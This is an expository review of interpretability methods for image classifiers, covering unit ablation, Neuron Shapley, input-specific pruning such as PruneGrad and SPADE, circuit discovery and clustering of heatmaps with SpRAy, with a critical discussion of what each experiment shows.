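In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran the fairer test. They took VGG-16 trained on Places and ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer separately for each class, by how much ablating each unit reduced accuracy on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on validation images. For a single class, they measured how accurately the network told that class from all other scenes, with the two sides balanced so that guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for "ski resort", whose four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

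| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues chose the units using one set of images and tested them on another, so selection on noise can't explain these results. Their work is the strongest support for Zhou and colleagues' claim that a network relies mostly on a few units to recognise a given class.

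The rankings for different classes still share many units, so a unit can be important to a class without being specific to it. With 365 classes and 20 places in each list, there are 7,300 places for 512 units, so the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that units in the top four for many classes tended to match a recognisable concept, such as snow or trees, more closely than units that were important to only one class or none.

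### Whether networks need selective units

Morcos had meanwhile returned to the question. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation tests a network that was trained with the missing unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of the units, and trained new networks with it.

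In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, penalising selectivity reduced its average by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 percentage points. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, lower selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. A further check found that the penalty had not simply moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

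*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, from the same year, concludes that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That follows if the aim is to learn what networks in general require, but not if it is to explain a particular network. A network trained without a bed unit must recognise bedrooms in some other way, but the AlexNet that has one loses 15 points on bedrooms without it.

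Leavitt and Morcos also warn that ablating units one at a time can miss units that have the same function. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found examples in a small digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one pair of units together made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes, all of which it had still classified correctly when either unit was removed alone.

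Meyes and colleagues then tested VGG-19, an ImageNet network with 16 convolutional layers, by removing groups of filters with similar weights, up to a quarter of a layer at a time. Two of the deeper layers mattered much more than the rest on average, but the ranking of layers varied from class to class, and the network did better on some classes without the removed filters. These gains also help explain why class and overall results differ, because they offset losses on other classes in the average. Some of the smaller gains may be noise, since there were only 50 validation images per class.

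### How Neuron Shapley works

Shapley values address redundancy by measuring what a unit adds when other units are also missing. Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley method made it practical to estimate these values for a network as large as Inception-v3.

1. Put all 17,216 filters in a random order.
2. Start with the complete network and remove the filters one at a time in that order. After each removal, measure the performance $V$ on a random batch of 128 images, and credit the filter with the fall in $V$.
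3. Stop when $V$ drops below a set threshold, and give every remaining filter a credit of zero for this order.
4. Repeat with new random orders, keeping an average credit and a confidence interval for each filter.
5. Stop measuring a filter once its interval lies clearly above or below the 100th largest average. Finish when this is true of every filter, which means that the top 100 are known.

Steps 3 and 5 each reduce the computation roughly tenfold. It still took about 45 million evaluations, which ran for 21 hours on 100 machines. The shortcut in step 5 reduced accuracy only slightly. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network that Ghorbani and Zou trained to tell men's faces from women's, the values it produced had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from the slower method.

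Step 3 works because a network stops functioning long before it runs out of filters. Removing about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random destroys its accuracy, and most orders stop after fewer than 1,500 removals. The scores therefore describe what a filter contributes to a nearly complete network, which limits how well they handle redundancy. A filter with one perfect substitute receives credit only if the substitute is removed first. When a filter is removed within the first 1,500 of 17,216 removals, its substitute is already gone only about 4% of the time. A redundant filter in Inception-v3 would therefore receive about 4% of the credit given to an irreplaceable filter with the same effect, whereas each of the two redundant inputs in the earlier example received half of the total credit. More exact estimates would not change this, because it is a property of Shapley values in such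 a network.

### Four rankings of the filters in a network

Ghorbani and Zou first used overall accuracy as $V$. They computed the scores on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested them on the other half. Removing the 10 highest-ranked filters reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance level. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Unlike the selective units in the AlexNet experiments, these filters matter to nearly everything the network does, and many of them are in early layers that detect colours and simple textures. Training with dropout, which randomly disables filters and so encourages redundancy, made SqueezeNet more robust, but removing its top 30 filters still made its accuracy collapse.

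Ghorbani and Zou then replaced overall accuracy with recall on one class and reported results for carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. For each class, removing its top 40 filters sharply reduced recall but left overall accuracy about the same. The class filters were more often in deep layers, and one of the two most critical zebra filters they illustrate responds to diagonal stripes.

Before computing the class rankings, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, about 3,400 filters. No class list could therefore share a filter with the global top 100, so the lack of overlap is not evidence that the filters behind a class differ from those behind the whole network. The exclusion also partly explains the small effect on overall accuracy, because the filters that contributed most to it were not candidates. Excluding them makes sense for finding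 filters that are peculiar to a class, but it means that the zebra list doesn't show which filters matter most for recognising zebras. A filter that every class needs could matter most for zebras and still be missing from the list.

The exclusion does not guarantee that the remaining filters include 40 whose removal nearly eliminates a class, so that result is a real finding. Bau and colleagues provide better evidence that the separation is not just an artefact of the exclusion. They excluded no units, and removing their top 20 for "ski resort" reduced overall accuracy by only 0.7 points.

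The class results are based on few images. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters on 25 images of each class and tested them on another 25, so each test image accounts for 4 percentage points of recall. For "carousel", removing the top 10 filters reduced recall to 20% (5 images), and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8% (2 images). When they ranked the filters by neuron conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to hidden units, the same removals left recall at 64% and 40%. The difference is large enough to be convincing for carousels, but carousel is only one of 1,000 classes.

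To study demographic groups, they returned to SqueezeNet. It was 98% accurate on CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces it was trained on, but only 54.7% accurate for Black women in PPB, a face collection with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. They used accuracy on PPB as $V$ and looked for the filters with the most negative scores, which are those that reduce accuracy on these faces. They chose the filters using half of the PPB images and tested on the rest. Removing these filters raised accuracy for Black women to 81.9% and the average over PPB from 84.9% to 91.7%, with only a small loss on CelebA. Using a new input set had exposed harmful filters that were hard to see in the original data. The ranking doesn't target inequality directly, because $V$ is average accuracy over the four groups and a filter can get a good score by helping any of them.

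The last ranking concerns adversarial images, which are photographs with small changes that fool a network but that people don't notice. Here, $V$ was the attacker's success rate on altered images minus the network's accuracy on clean ones. The attack exploited the highest-ranked filters most. Removing 16 of them reduced the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and the network's accuracy on clean images from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were missing could still design a successful attack.

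The rank correlation between the adversarial scores and the ordinary accuracy scores was only 0.3. Ghorbani and Zou take this to mean that filters interact differently on altered images than on clean ones. That may be true, but the number is not a clean measure of it, because they changed the performance measure along with the images. By additivity, a filter's adversarial score is

$$\phi_i(\text{attack success})-\phi_i(\text{clean accuracy}),$$

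so the second term is the ordinary score with its sign reversed. Subtracting it pushes the correlation down even if the same filters serve both purposes. Noise has a similar effect, because most of the 17,216 filters have scores close to zero and their order is largely arbitrary. A correlation of 0.3 shows that the adversarial ranking differs from the ordinary one, but much of the difference could come from the definition of $V$.

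### Class masks from decision trees

Ablation ranks units for one class at a time. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, found units for many classes at once by replacing the last part of a network with a decision tree. They used a VGG16 that sorted small images into 16 ImageNet classes. They trained the tree to predict the class from the 8,192 outputs of the network's last convolutional layer. Each output is one filter at one position in the image, a finer unit than the whole filters in the experiments above.

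At each branching point, the tree computes a weighted sum $w\cdot z$ of the outputs $z$ and sends the image right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative. During training, a penalty set most of the weights to zero, so the tree used only 1,366 of the 8,192 outputs. Its test error was 7.9%, compared with 6.8% for the network.

The weights show how to control an image's route through the tree. The outputs in $z$ are never negative, so if all the outputs with positive weights are set to zero, the sum can't be positive and every image goes left. A *mask* is a list of outputs to switch off. A mask that blocks the branch ending at "goldfish" stops the tree from ever predicting that class. To make the tree predict goldfish for every image, a mask blocks every wrong turn on the way from the top of the tree to that branch.

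Hada and colleagues then applied the masks to the original network. This step is important because a tree can copy a network's answers without using the same features. The masks for excluding a class generally worked, though better for some classes than for others, and the masks for forcing a class worked for nearly all images. About 200 of the 8,192 features were critical, as were about 40 of 800 in a smaller network for MNIST digits. As a control, Hada and colleagues mixed the features with a rotation before training a sparse tree, and the error rose to 11.3%. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result that individual units are more class-specific than random combinations.

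The excluding masks are close to a class accuracy drop and support the same conclusion. The forcing masks are weaker evidence about how the network normally works, because they also add small positive values to the features that favour the target class. Hada and colleagues note that the tree would still predict the target class if these values replaced the image's own features. A forcing mask may therefore succeed partly by supplying false evidence for a goldfish. That would show that the network responds to such evidence, but not that it uses the same features to recognise real goldfish. Hada and colleagues also tested only 16 and 10 classes, and separating 16 classes probably takes fewer features than separating 1,000.

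### Contribution decomposition and newer networks

Measuring every unit by ablation requires a separate run for each one, but gradients can score all the units in a layer together. In *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) used gradients to build a table with one row per feature and one column per class. Each entry is the feature's average gradient-weighted activation on that class's images, so each column gives a ranking of the features for one class. On ImageNet, a network that kept only the top 25% of its features was 68.9% accurate, compared with 70.6% for the full network. With only the other 75%, it was 3.4% accurate. Gradient scores can evidently find the features that a network needs for its classes, although a quarter of a layer is far more than the 20 units that were enough for one class in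 Bau and colleagues' experiment.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, looked for groups of units instead of ranking units individually. Their method, CODEC, first uses Integrated Gradients to compute how much each channel in a layer of ResNet-50 contributes to the score of the predicted class, for each of 50,000 ImageNet images. A sparse autoencoder then describes each image's contributions as a sum of a few recurring *modes*, each a set of weights over channels that tend to contribute together. Melander and colleagues used class labels only after this step, to find the mode whose strength best tracked each class.

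Melander and colleagues tested the modes by ablating the channels with the largest weights, and also by keeping only those channels. For the spider class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. They repeated the tests for all 1,000 classes and compared the results with those for modes computed from the channels' activations. The contribution modes needed fewer channels to eliminate a class, and their advantage was clearest in the middle and later layers. These results extend the pattern from AlexNet and VGG to a more modern convolutional network. The test was less strict than Bau and colleagues' in one respect, because the test images came from the same collection used to find the modes.

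*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) provides some evidence from outside image classification, using ablations in a general-purpose audio model. Removing 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech reduced accuracy on those two emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. Removing 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz music improved accuracy on country and pop, much as accuracy on some image classes improved in VGG-19.

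The results are weaker for transformers, the type of network behind most current AI systems. Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ViT-B, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and processes them together. Removing the top channels of a contribution mode still hurt performance on the target class more than on a random other class, but the effect was smaller than in ResNet-50. One reason is that a transformer's layers add their results to a running total, so information can bypass any one layer. Removing a whole attention layer, or a whole layer of the other main type, reduced the network's performance by only about 10%. They also suggest that adding up contributions over all patches, as they had done over positions in ResNet-50, may not suit how a transformer organises its computation. They timed how long it takes to calculate contributions in a language model with 5.4 billion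 parameters, but did not search that model for modes.

Modes based on activations failed in the deeper half of ViT-B, where removing the channels most active for a class harmed other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these channels detect the class but suppress its score. Their test used only ten images per class in each trial, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If this explanation is right, a unit can be highly selective for a class and still make the network less likely to predict it, and a ranking by selectivity would not show this.

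## Ranking features for one image or a few

A class-level ranking still averages over photographs that may have little in common. Some photographs of albatrosses show the bird in flight and others show only its head, so a unit that determines the prediction for one may be inactive for another. Ranking units for a single image avoids this averaging. Researchers score each unit's contribution to the prediction for that image, keep the top fraction, and examine the reduced network.

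### Pruning a network for one image

Engineers prune networks, meaning that they remove units or connections, to make them smaller and faster. They normally decide what to remove by looking at performance on a whole dataset. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, pruned for one image instead. Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain and $m$ a mask with one entry per unit, 1 to keep the unit and 0 to switch it off. The goal is

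$$\min_{m}\;|f(x;m)-f(x)|\quad\text{with at most }\kappa\text{ units kept}.$$

A unit here is one filter at one position in the image. Trying every mask is impossible, so Khakzar and colleagues assumed that each unit's effect can be judged separately and estimated it from the gradient:

$$s_i=\left|a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\right|,$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation. A unit with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6, while a silent unit scores 0 whatever its gradient. One backward pass gives every score. After setting the lowest-scoring units to zero, a second backward pass through the reduced network gives a heatmap of the pixels. The method, PruneGrad, is therefore almost as cheap as a plain gradient.

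Khakzar and colleagues could remove about half of the units without changing the output. When they allowed an average change of 15%, they could remove 70% of the units in ResNet-50, but removing more than about 80% changed the output a great deal. They say that pruning makes gradients reflect "global" importance, by which they mean the effect of removing a feature rather than changing it slightly. They do not mean its importance over a dataset.

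They tested the heatmaps in three ways. If heatmaps depend on what the network has learned, they should change when its weights are replaced with random ones. PruneGrad's heatmaps changed about as much as plain gradients did, while Guided Backpropagation, known for sharp pictures, failed this test. They then deleted the lowest-scoring pixels from each image, and the output changed less with PruneGrad than with the other methods. This result is the most useful because they ran the test on the original network, not the pruned one.

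The last test was to delete the highest-scoring pixels and train new networks on what was left. PruneGrad's deletions lowered accuracy far more than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, but no more than those of Grad-CAM, an older method that produces coarse heatmaps from a late layer. The results are also weaker evidence about the original network, because the test measures the accuracy of retrained ones.

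### One unit, several roles

Many units respond to several unrelated things. A score computed over a dataset mixes all of a unit's roles, but the unit may play only one of them in a given image. In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and Alistarh (2023) try to isolate that role by removing connections between units.

1. Make many altered copies of the image by cropping it and changing its colours at random.
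2. Run the copies through the full network and record the inputs $X_l$ and outputs $Y_l$ of each layer $l$.
3. For each layer, find a set of weights $W$, most of them zero, that makes $\|WX_l-Y_l\|^2$ as small as possible.
4. Apply any attribution method to the reduced network.

To test this, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues deliberately gave one unit a second role. They pasted a fish emoji onto 400 ImageNet photographs, relabelled them "albatross" and trained a ResNet-50 on them, so that its "albatross" output unit responded to both the bird and the emoji. They then examined the unit with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it strongly excites a chosen unit. In the full network, this produced a mixture of natural and unnatural colours with few recognisable shapes. The visualisation clearly showed a bird's head and neck after they pruned the network using an ordinary albatross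 photograph, and showed the emoji after they pruned it using a photograph that contained one.

A view of the whole dataset can also miss one of a unit's roles. In a toy problem, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues trained a small network to recognise points inside either of two circles, one larger than the other. Visualisations of the output unit always landed near the centre of the larger circle. The smaller circle showed up only when they pruned the network using a point inside it.

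The planted emoji also provides a known right answer for heatmaps, since the emoji should decide the prediction. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues measured the AUC, the chance that a random emoji pixel scores higher than a random pixel from elsewhere. Pruning raised the average AUC across ten attribution methods and 140 images from 90.1% to 95.8%. They chose how heavily to prune each layer by maximising AUC on other images, which favours their method. However, they kept those settings for a collection of faces and one of food photographs, where the average gains were larger, at 8 and 12 points.

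They also varied the images used for pruning, with 100 test images:

| Images used for pruning | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None (full network) | 90.1% |
| The image itself | 95.6% |
| Another image with the same emoji | 69.7% |
| 10,240 images with the same emoji | 69.4% |
| Another image of the same class | 58.3% |
| All training images of the class | 56.0% |
| 10,240 random images | 56.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The low values in the last three rows make sense because few if any of those images contain the emoji, so pruning on them removes the connections that respond to it. The two rows above them are more surprising. If pruning isolated a general "fish emoji" role, a network pruned on one picture with the emoji should explain another such picture well, but it does much worse than the full network. SPADE seems to isolate what the network does with a single picture. The amount of pruning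 may explain part of the drop for the 10,240 images, since a setting that suits one picture could remove too many connections for thousands of pictures.

Heatmaps and visualisations are only useful if people can draw correct conclusions from them. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested this with 24 volunteers and 100 photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified. Volunteers saw a visualisation of one output unit and two regions of the photograph, and were asked which region activated the unit. They were right 56.7% of the time with visualisations from the full network and 69.8% with those from the network pruned by SPADE. Much of the gain came from fewer undecided answers, which fell from 22.9% to 12.6%. The regions came from the full network, so the volunteers were not just learning about the pruned one. But another attribution method had picked those regions, so a "right" answer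 is one that agrees with that method.

SPADE's main practical drawback is speed. It takes 41 minutes to prune ResNet-50 for one image on a single graphics card.

### The critical-pathways objection

Both methods assume that a small network with the same output works the same way as the large one. Two years after PruneGrad, much the same team showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) that this can be false, because removing one unit can switch on another that was silent.

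A network with three units is enough to see the problem. Suppose that units $A$ and $B$ both have an activation of 1 on some image, and that

$$C=\max(0,\,2A-3B),\qquad y=2B+C.$$

In the full network, $C$ is 0 and the output $y$ is 2, all of it from $B$. Removing $B$ raises $C$ to 2, so the output is still 2. The reduced network of $A$ and $C$ reproduces the output exactly, but through a unit that contributed nothing to the original prediction.

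Khakzar and colleagues designed a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to find such solutions in a real network. The algorithm uses the same activation-times-gradient score as PruneGrad.

1. Score every unit.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring unit whose score is not zero.
3. Score the units again and repeat until the network is small enough.

Ordinary pruning would remove silent units first, because they score zero. This algorithm spares them, so they can become active as it removes other units. In the three-unit example, only $B$ has a score above zero, so the algorithm removes it first. Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the units. About 69% of the units it kept had been silent in the full network.

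Because a perverse algorithm shows only that bad solutions exist, Khakzar and colleagues also tested distillation-guided routing, a published method for finding the units behind a prediction. It gives each unit a multiplier and adjusts the multipliers to preserve the output while keeping their total small. When every multiplier started at 1, about 8% of the selected units had originally been silent. With random starting values, the selection strayed much further from the originally active units. The problem therefore affects a method that people use, but its size depends on the multipliers' starting values, which the method's inventors hadn't discussed.

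### Selecting units by contribution

The proposed remedy is to score every unit once, in the full network, and keep those that contribute most to the output. Khakzar and colleagues scored units in two ways, by activation times gradient and by Integrated Gradients applied to each unit with zero as the reference. Both methods give silent units a score of zero, so neither can select them. The researchers also held the remaining units at their original values instead of setting them to zero, which prevents silent units from becoming active.

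To compare the selections, they generated images that strongly activated the output when only the selected units could respond. For a photograph of figs, the units chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs even with 98% of the network excluded. Most selections made by pruning produced something like noise. The exception was distillation-guided routing with multipliers starting at 1. This result is consistent with its low share of silent units.

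Khakzar and colleagues also made heatmaps from the units chosen by contribution. Deleting the pixels these heatmaps ranked lowest changed an ImageNet network's output about a quarter as much as deleting those ranked lowest by Integrated Gradients applied directly to pixels. Grad-CAM did about as well as the unit-based heatmaps. These tests support scoring units instead of pixels, but they don't show that selecting units by contribution beats selecting them by pruning. Khakzar and colleagues left the pruning selections out of these tests because they considered it senseless to make heatmaps from units that don't encode the important parts of the image.

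A silent unit may still matter. A stripe detector's silence, for example, may be good evidence that the animal is a horse and not a zebra. The unit gets no credit only because the reference is zero, which makes its silence the same as its absence. If the reference were the unit's average activation, as in Neuron Shapley, a silent unit could receive a positive or negative score. The 69% figure therefore shows that the reduced network computes its answer differently, but not that every silent unit was irrelevant.

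The objection applies more to PruneGrad's stated goal than to its procedure. PruneGrad scores the units once and removes the silent ones first, so it already selects by contribution. The objection also applies less to SPADE than to a method that matches only the final output, because SPADE has to approximate the output of every layer. But the approximation is imperfect, and small errors in early layers could still activate units that should be silent.

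Recent work on language models suggests that many different selections can reproduce the same behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou (2026) searched for circuits, which are subsets of a network's units or connections proposed as responsible for a behaviour. The circuits found for common and rare input words had different connections, even though the task was the same. Yet these circuits worked on each other's inputs, and swapping internal activations between common and rare words showed no reliable difference in the computation. This agrees with Khakzar and colleagues that a reduced network is not unique, but it makes the consequences look milder. Two different lists of connections may describe the same computation, so a difference between the lists for two images doesn't prove that the network treated the images differently.

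### Attributes for many images and for one

Hidden units are hard to compare by eye, but visible attributes are not. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, a system that ranks attributes such as glasses or ear shape by how much changing them affects a classifier. StylEx trains an image generator to reproduce photographs while preserving the classifier's output for them. The generator has many internal settings, called style coordinates, and changing one of them tends to change one visible attribute. If $\tilde x_s$ is image $x$ after a change to coordinate $s$, the average effect on class $c$ is

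$$\bar\Delta_s=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[z_c(\tilde x_s)-z_c(x)\big],$$

where $D$ contains images that the classifier assigns to other classes.

The search procedure, AttFind, picks the coordinate with the largest average effect, discards the images on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats this with the remaining images. Each later attribute is therefore chosen for its average effect on images that the earlier attributes affected little. Attributes that matter for only a minority of images are more likely to be picked this way than they would be in a ranking by average effect over all images.

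For a single image, StylEx can choose attributes in two ways. "Independent" selection measures each attribute's effect on that image and picks those with the largest effects. "Subset" selection changes one attribute at a time, each time picking the one with the most effect given those already changed, until the classifier changes its decision. This can find attributes that matter only in combination. For one photograph of a leaf, three attributes each had a small effect, but together they switched the decision between "healthy" and "sick".

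The features that most affect a classifier's output for one image can differ from those with the largest average effects. For a classifier that judged whether a face looked young or old, the five attributes with the largest effects on one person's photograph were not the five with the largest average effects. The average ranking would have misled someone who wanted to know why the classifier judged that person old. This single example doesn't show how often the two rankings differ.

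Changing up to ten attributes reversed the age classifier's decision for 93.9% of face images, but reversed a cat-and-dog classifier's decision for only 25% of images. Reaching 94% with the cat-and-dog classifier took 40 attributes. StylEx also measures something different from ablation, because it can add features that the image lacks. Adding glasses to a face shows how the classifier would respond to them, but only their absence could have contributed to the original prediction.

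### What a handful of examples can represent

Someone with a few example images can average the scores or count how often each unit makes the top of the list. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses counting for language models. If $C_i$ is the set of top-scoring units for input $i$, the combined selection is

$$S_P=\Big\{u:\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\big|\{i:u\in C_i\}\big|\ge P\Big\},$$

the units that appear for at least a share $P$ of the $n$ inputs. That work used 1,000 inputs per task. With five images, the same rule can easily miss a feature that matters or keep one that the images share by accident.

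Ranking features on only a few images can miss a feature. For example, a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse photographs have a watermark, so five drawn at random have a 33% chance of including none. If a watermark detector made an image's top list exactly when the image had a watermark, it would appear in at least three of the five lists only 6% of the time, and a majority rule would nearly always leave it out.

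Features that the images share by chance cause the opposite error. If 70% of horse photographs show grass, there is a 17% chance that all five do, and the chance is much higher if the photographs come from one farm. Units that respond to grass may then appear in every list. If the network uses grass for these five images, the ranking describes them correctly, but it is weak evidence about which units matter for horses on a beach. A shared pose or camera angle causes the same problem. No rule for combining the five lists can separate the horse from anything else present in all five pictures.

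In practice, these explanations can include an image's background. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start from the units that respond unusually strongly to an image and follow their connections through the later layers. For one photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits, including one for the sky behind it. The circuits as a whole clearly mattered to the network. In ResNet-50, switching off their units reduced the average class score from 17.2 to 6.4, while switching off the same number of random units reduced it only to 15.7. But this test switches off all of an image's circuits together, so it doesn't show how much the sky contributed.

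The same method can find circuits that several images share. Kwon and colleagues found a wheel circuit common to tanks, minibuses and moving vans. Choosing images from different classes helps isolate the wheel circuit, because these vehicles have less in common besides wheels than five photographs of the same minibus would. The images might still share other features, such as a road under every vehicle.

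Another answer is to compare each image with a version that lacks the object. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used copies of ImageNet photographs in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. They ran the original and edited versions through a vision transformer, then replaced the original's signal along one connection at a time with the signal from the edited version. If this hardly affected the class score, they left the connection out of the circuit. Background grass appears in both versions, so a connection that carries only information about grass should be left out.

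This removes the background's contribution but not that of the pose, because the pose disappears along with the object. It can also remove features that matter. A watermark in the corner of a horse photograph would appear in both versions, so it would receive no credit even if the network relied on it. The method is therefore good for studying how a network recognises the object itself but poor for detecting reliance on the background.

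Very small sets also limit statistical checks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes example images at random to find circuits guaranteed not to change when someone edits a few examples. With only 50 images, its stricter settings sometimes left no more than three images per trial, too few to recover a stable circuit.

### Do the findings carry over to vision transformers?

The general procedure carries over to transformers, but the strongest evidence for it comes from convolutional networks. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues planted their emojis in convolutional networks, and the experiments on silent units used VGG-16. Kwon and colleagues, however, applied their method to several vision transformers. In one of them, a photograph of a cauliflower produced a circuit for round shapes, and the circuit also responded to balls and hot-air balloons.

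The effect of pruning on heatmaps may depend on the architecture. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) studied ordinary pruning for a whole dataset. As pruning lowered accuracy, heatmap quality scores stayed the same or rose in convolutional networks but generally fell in vision transformers. Attention maps and Grad-CAM were more stable. Although the study didn't test pruning for one image, its results are a reason not to assume that SPADE's gains would appear in a transformer.

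The distinction between silent and active units is also less clear in vision transformers. VGG-16 sets every negative signal to exactly zero, but most vision transformers use a smoother function that rarely gives exactly zero, so one can't count silent units in the same way. A reduced transformer could still reach the right output through a different computation.

Attention also makes it harder to tell which part of an image a unit responds to. In a convolutional network, the unit's position roughly shows this. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, point out that a transformer mixes information from distant patches even in its early layers, so a unit can be active at one patch because of something on the other side of the image. They therefore trace each activation back to the pixels that caused it in that particular image.

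The closest counterpart to the albatross example is *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which studied how the CLIP and DINO families of image models recognise abstract ideas such as "angry" in simple icons. They approximated parts of each model with a larger set of sparse features and traced a separate circuit for every image, scoring connections by activation times gradient. An icon might suggest anger through flames and an upset face, or contain the word itself. Icons with written words used a different route through the model from purely pictorial ones, so averaging over all the icons for a concept would blend the two routes.

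Ding and colleagues include only positive contributions in their circuits, so they leave out features that lower a score, like the suppressing channels that Melander and colleagues suspected in ViT-B. Ding and colleagues also let a feature's label change with the image. A feature associated with both "red" and "circle" gets only the label "red" if the icon contains no circle. This rule prevents some wrong labels, but it relies on a description of the icon, not a measurement of what the feature does. For a red circle, the feature keeps both labels, and finding out which property the model was using would require a further experiment, such as changing the colour while keeping the shape.

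## Finding groups of inputs that the model treats alike

Ding and colleagues knew in advance which icons contained written words, so they could check whether the model processed those icons differently. Researchers usually don't know the relevant groups in advance. Class labels may not be enough to identify them, because a network can recognise a single class in several ways. A class-level ranking averages these strategies together and obscures their differences, while a ranking for one image doesn't show how common its strategy is. Several methods therefore compute attribution scores for every input and group inputs with similar scores.

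### Clustering heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first of these methods, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It has five steps.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the model. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.
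2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small, uniform size. This speeds up the comparison and leaves fewer numbers to compare.
3. Group the heatmaps by spectral clustering, which links each heatmap to those most like it and looks for sets with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Decide how many groups are worth inspecting. The clustering produces a sorted list of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two neighbours in the list (an eigengap) indicates well-separated groups.
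5. Look at the images and heatmaps in each group and work out what they have in common.

SpRAy found four groups among the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, where the watermark is a copyright tag. In one group, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, they highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two, they highlighted the copyright tag, with portrait-format photographs in one group and landscape-format photographs in the other. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that isn't a neural network.

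A heatmap only suggests that the model relies on the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident that the photograph showed a horse. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained on the same collection.

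That network also had a flaw, which they had missed when they checked its heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes. It accepted only square images, so they had padded the others at the borders. SpRAy's eigengaps for "aeroplane" pointed to several distinct strategies, one of which used the padding. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, so their padding is recognisably featureless. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

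### Where the heat falls and what lies under it

The two tag groups in the horse photographs support the objection that clustered heatmaps reflect position. The classifier used one clue, but SpRAy split it into two groups, probably because the tag lands in a different place after portrait and landscape heatmaps are resized to the same shape. A person can easily merge two groups, but a tag that could appear anywhere would be harder to detect, because its heatmaps might have too little in common to form a group at all. The padding was easier to detect in this respect because it's always at the border.

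Clustering heatmaps alone can also cause the opposite error, grouping different features because they appear in the same place. In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) give the example of skin photographs in which a ruler often lies along the bottom edge. The ruler is an artifact of how the doctor took the picture, but its heatmap would look similar to that of an unusual structure at the bottom of a lesion, which is a medical sign. Their method, GEBI, therefore compresses each image to 10 numbers and its heatmap to 20, joins the two lists and clusters the result.

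The comparison used a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. SpRAy put nearly all the images into two of its four groups, leaving 14 images in the third and 4 in the fourth. With better compression, the groups became similar in size, but images with black frames (a by-product of some skin cameras) were still spread over all four. GEBI put most of the framed images into one group. Another of its groups contained mostly pale lesions, often with a visible ruler.

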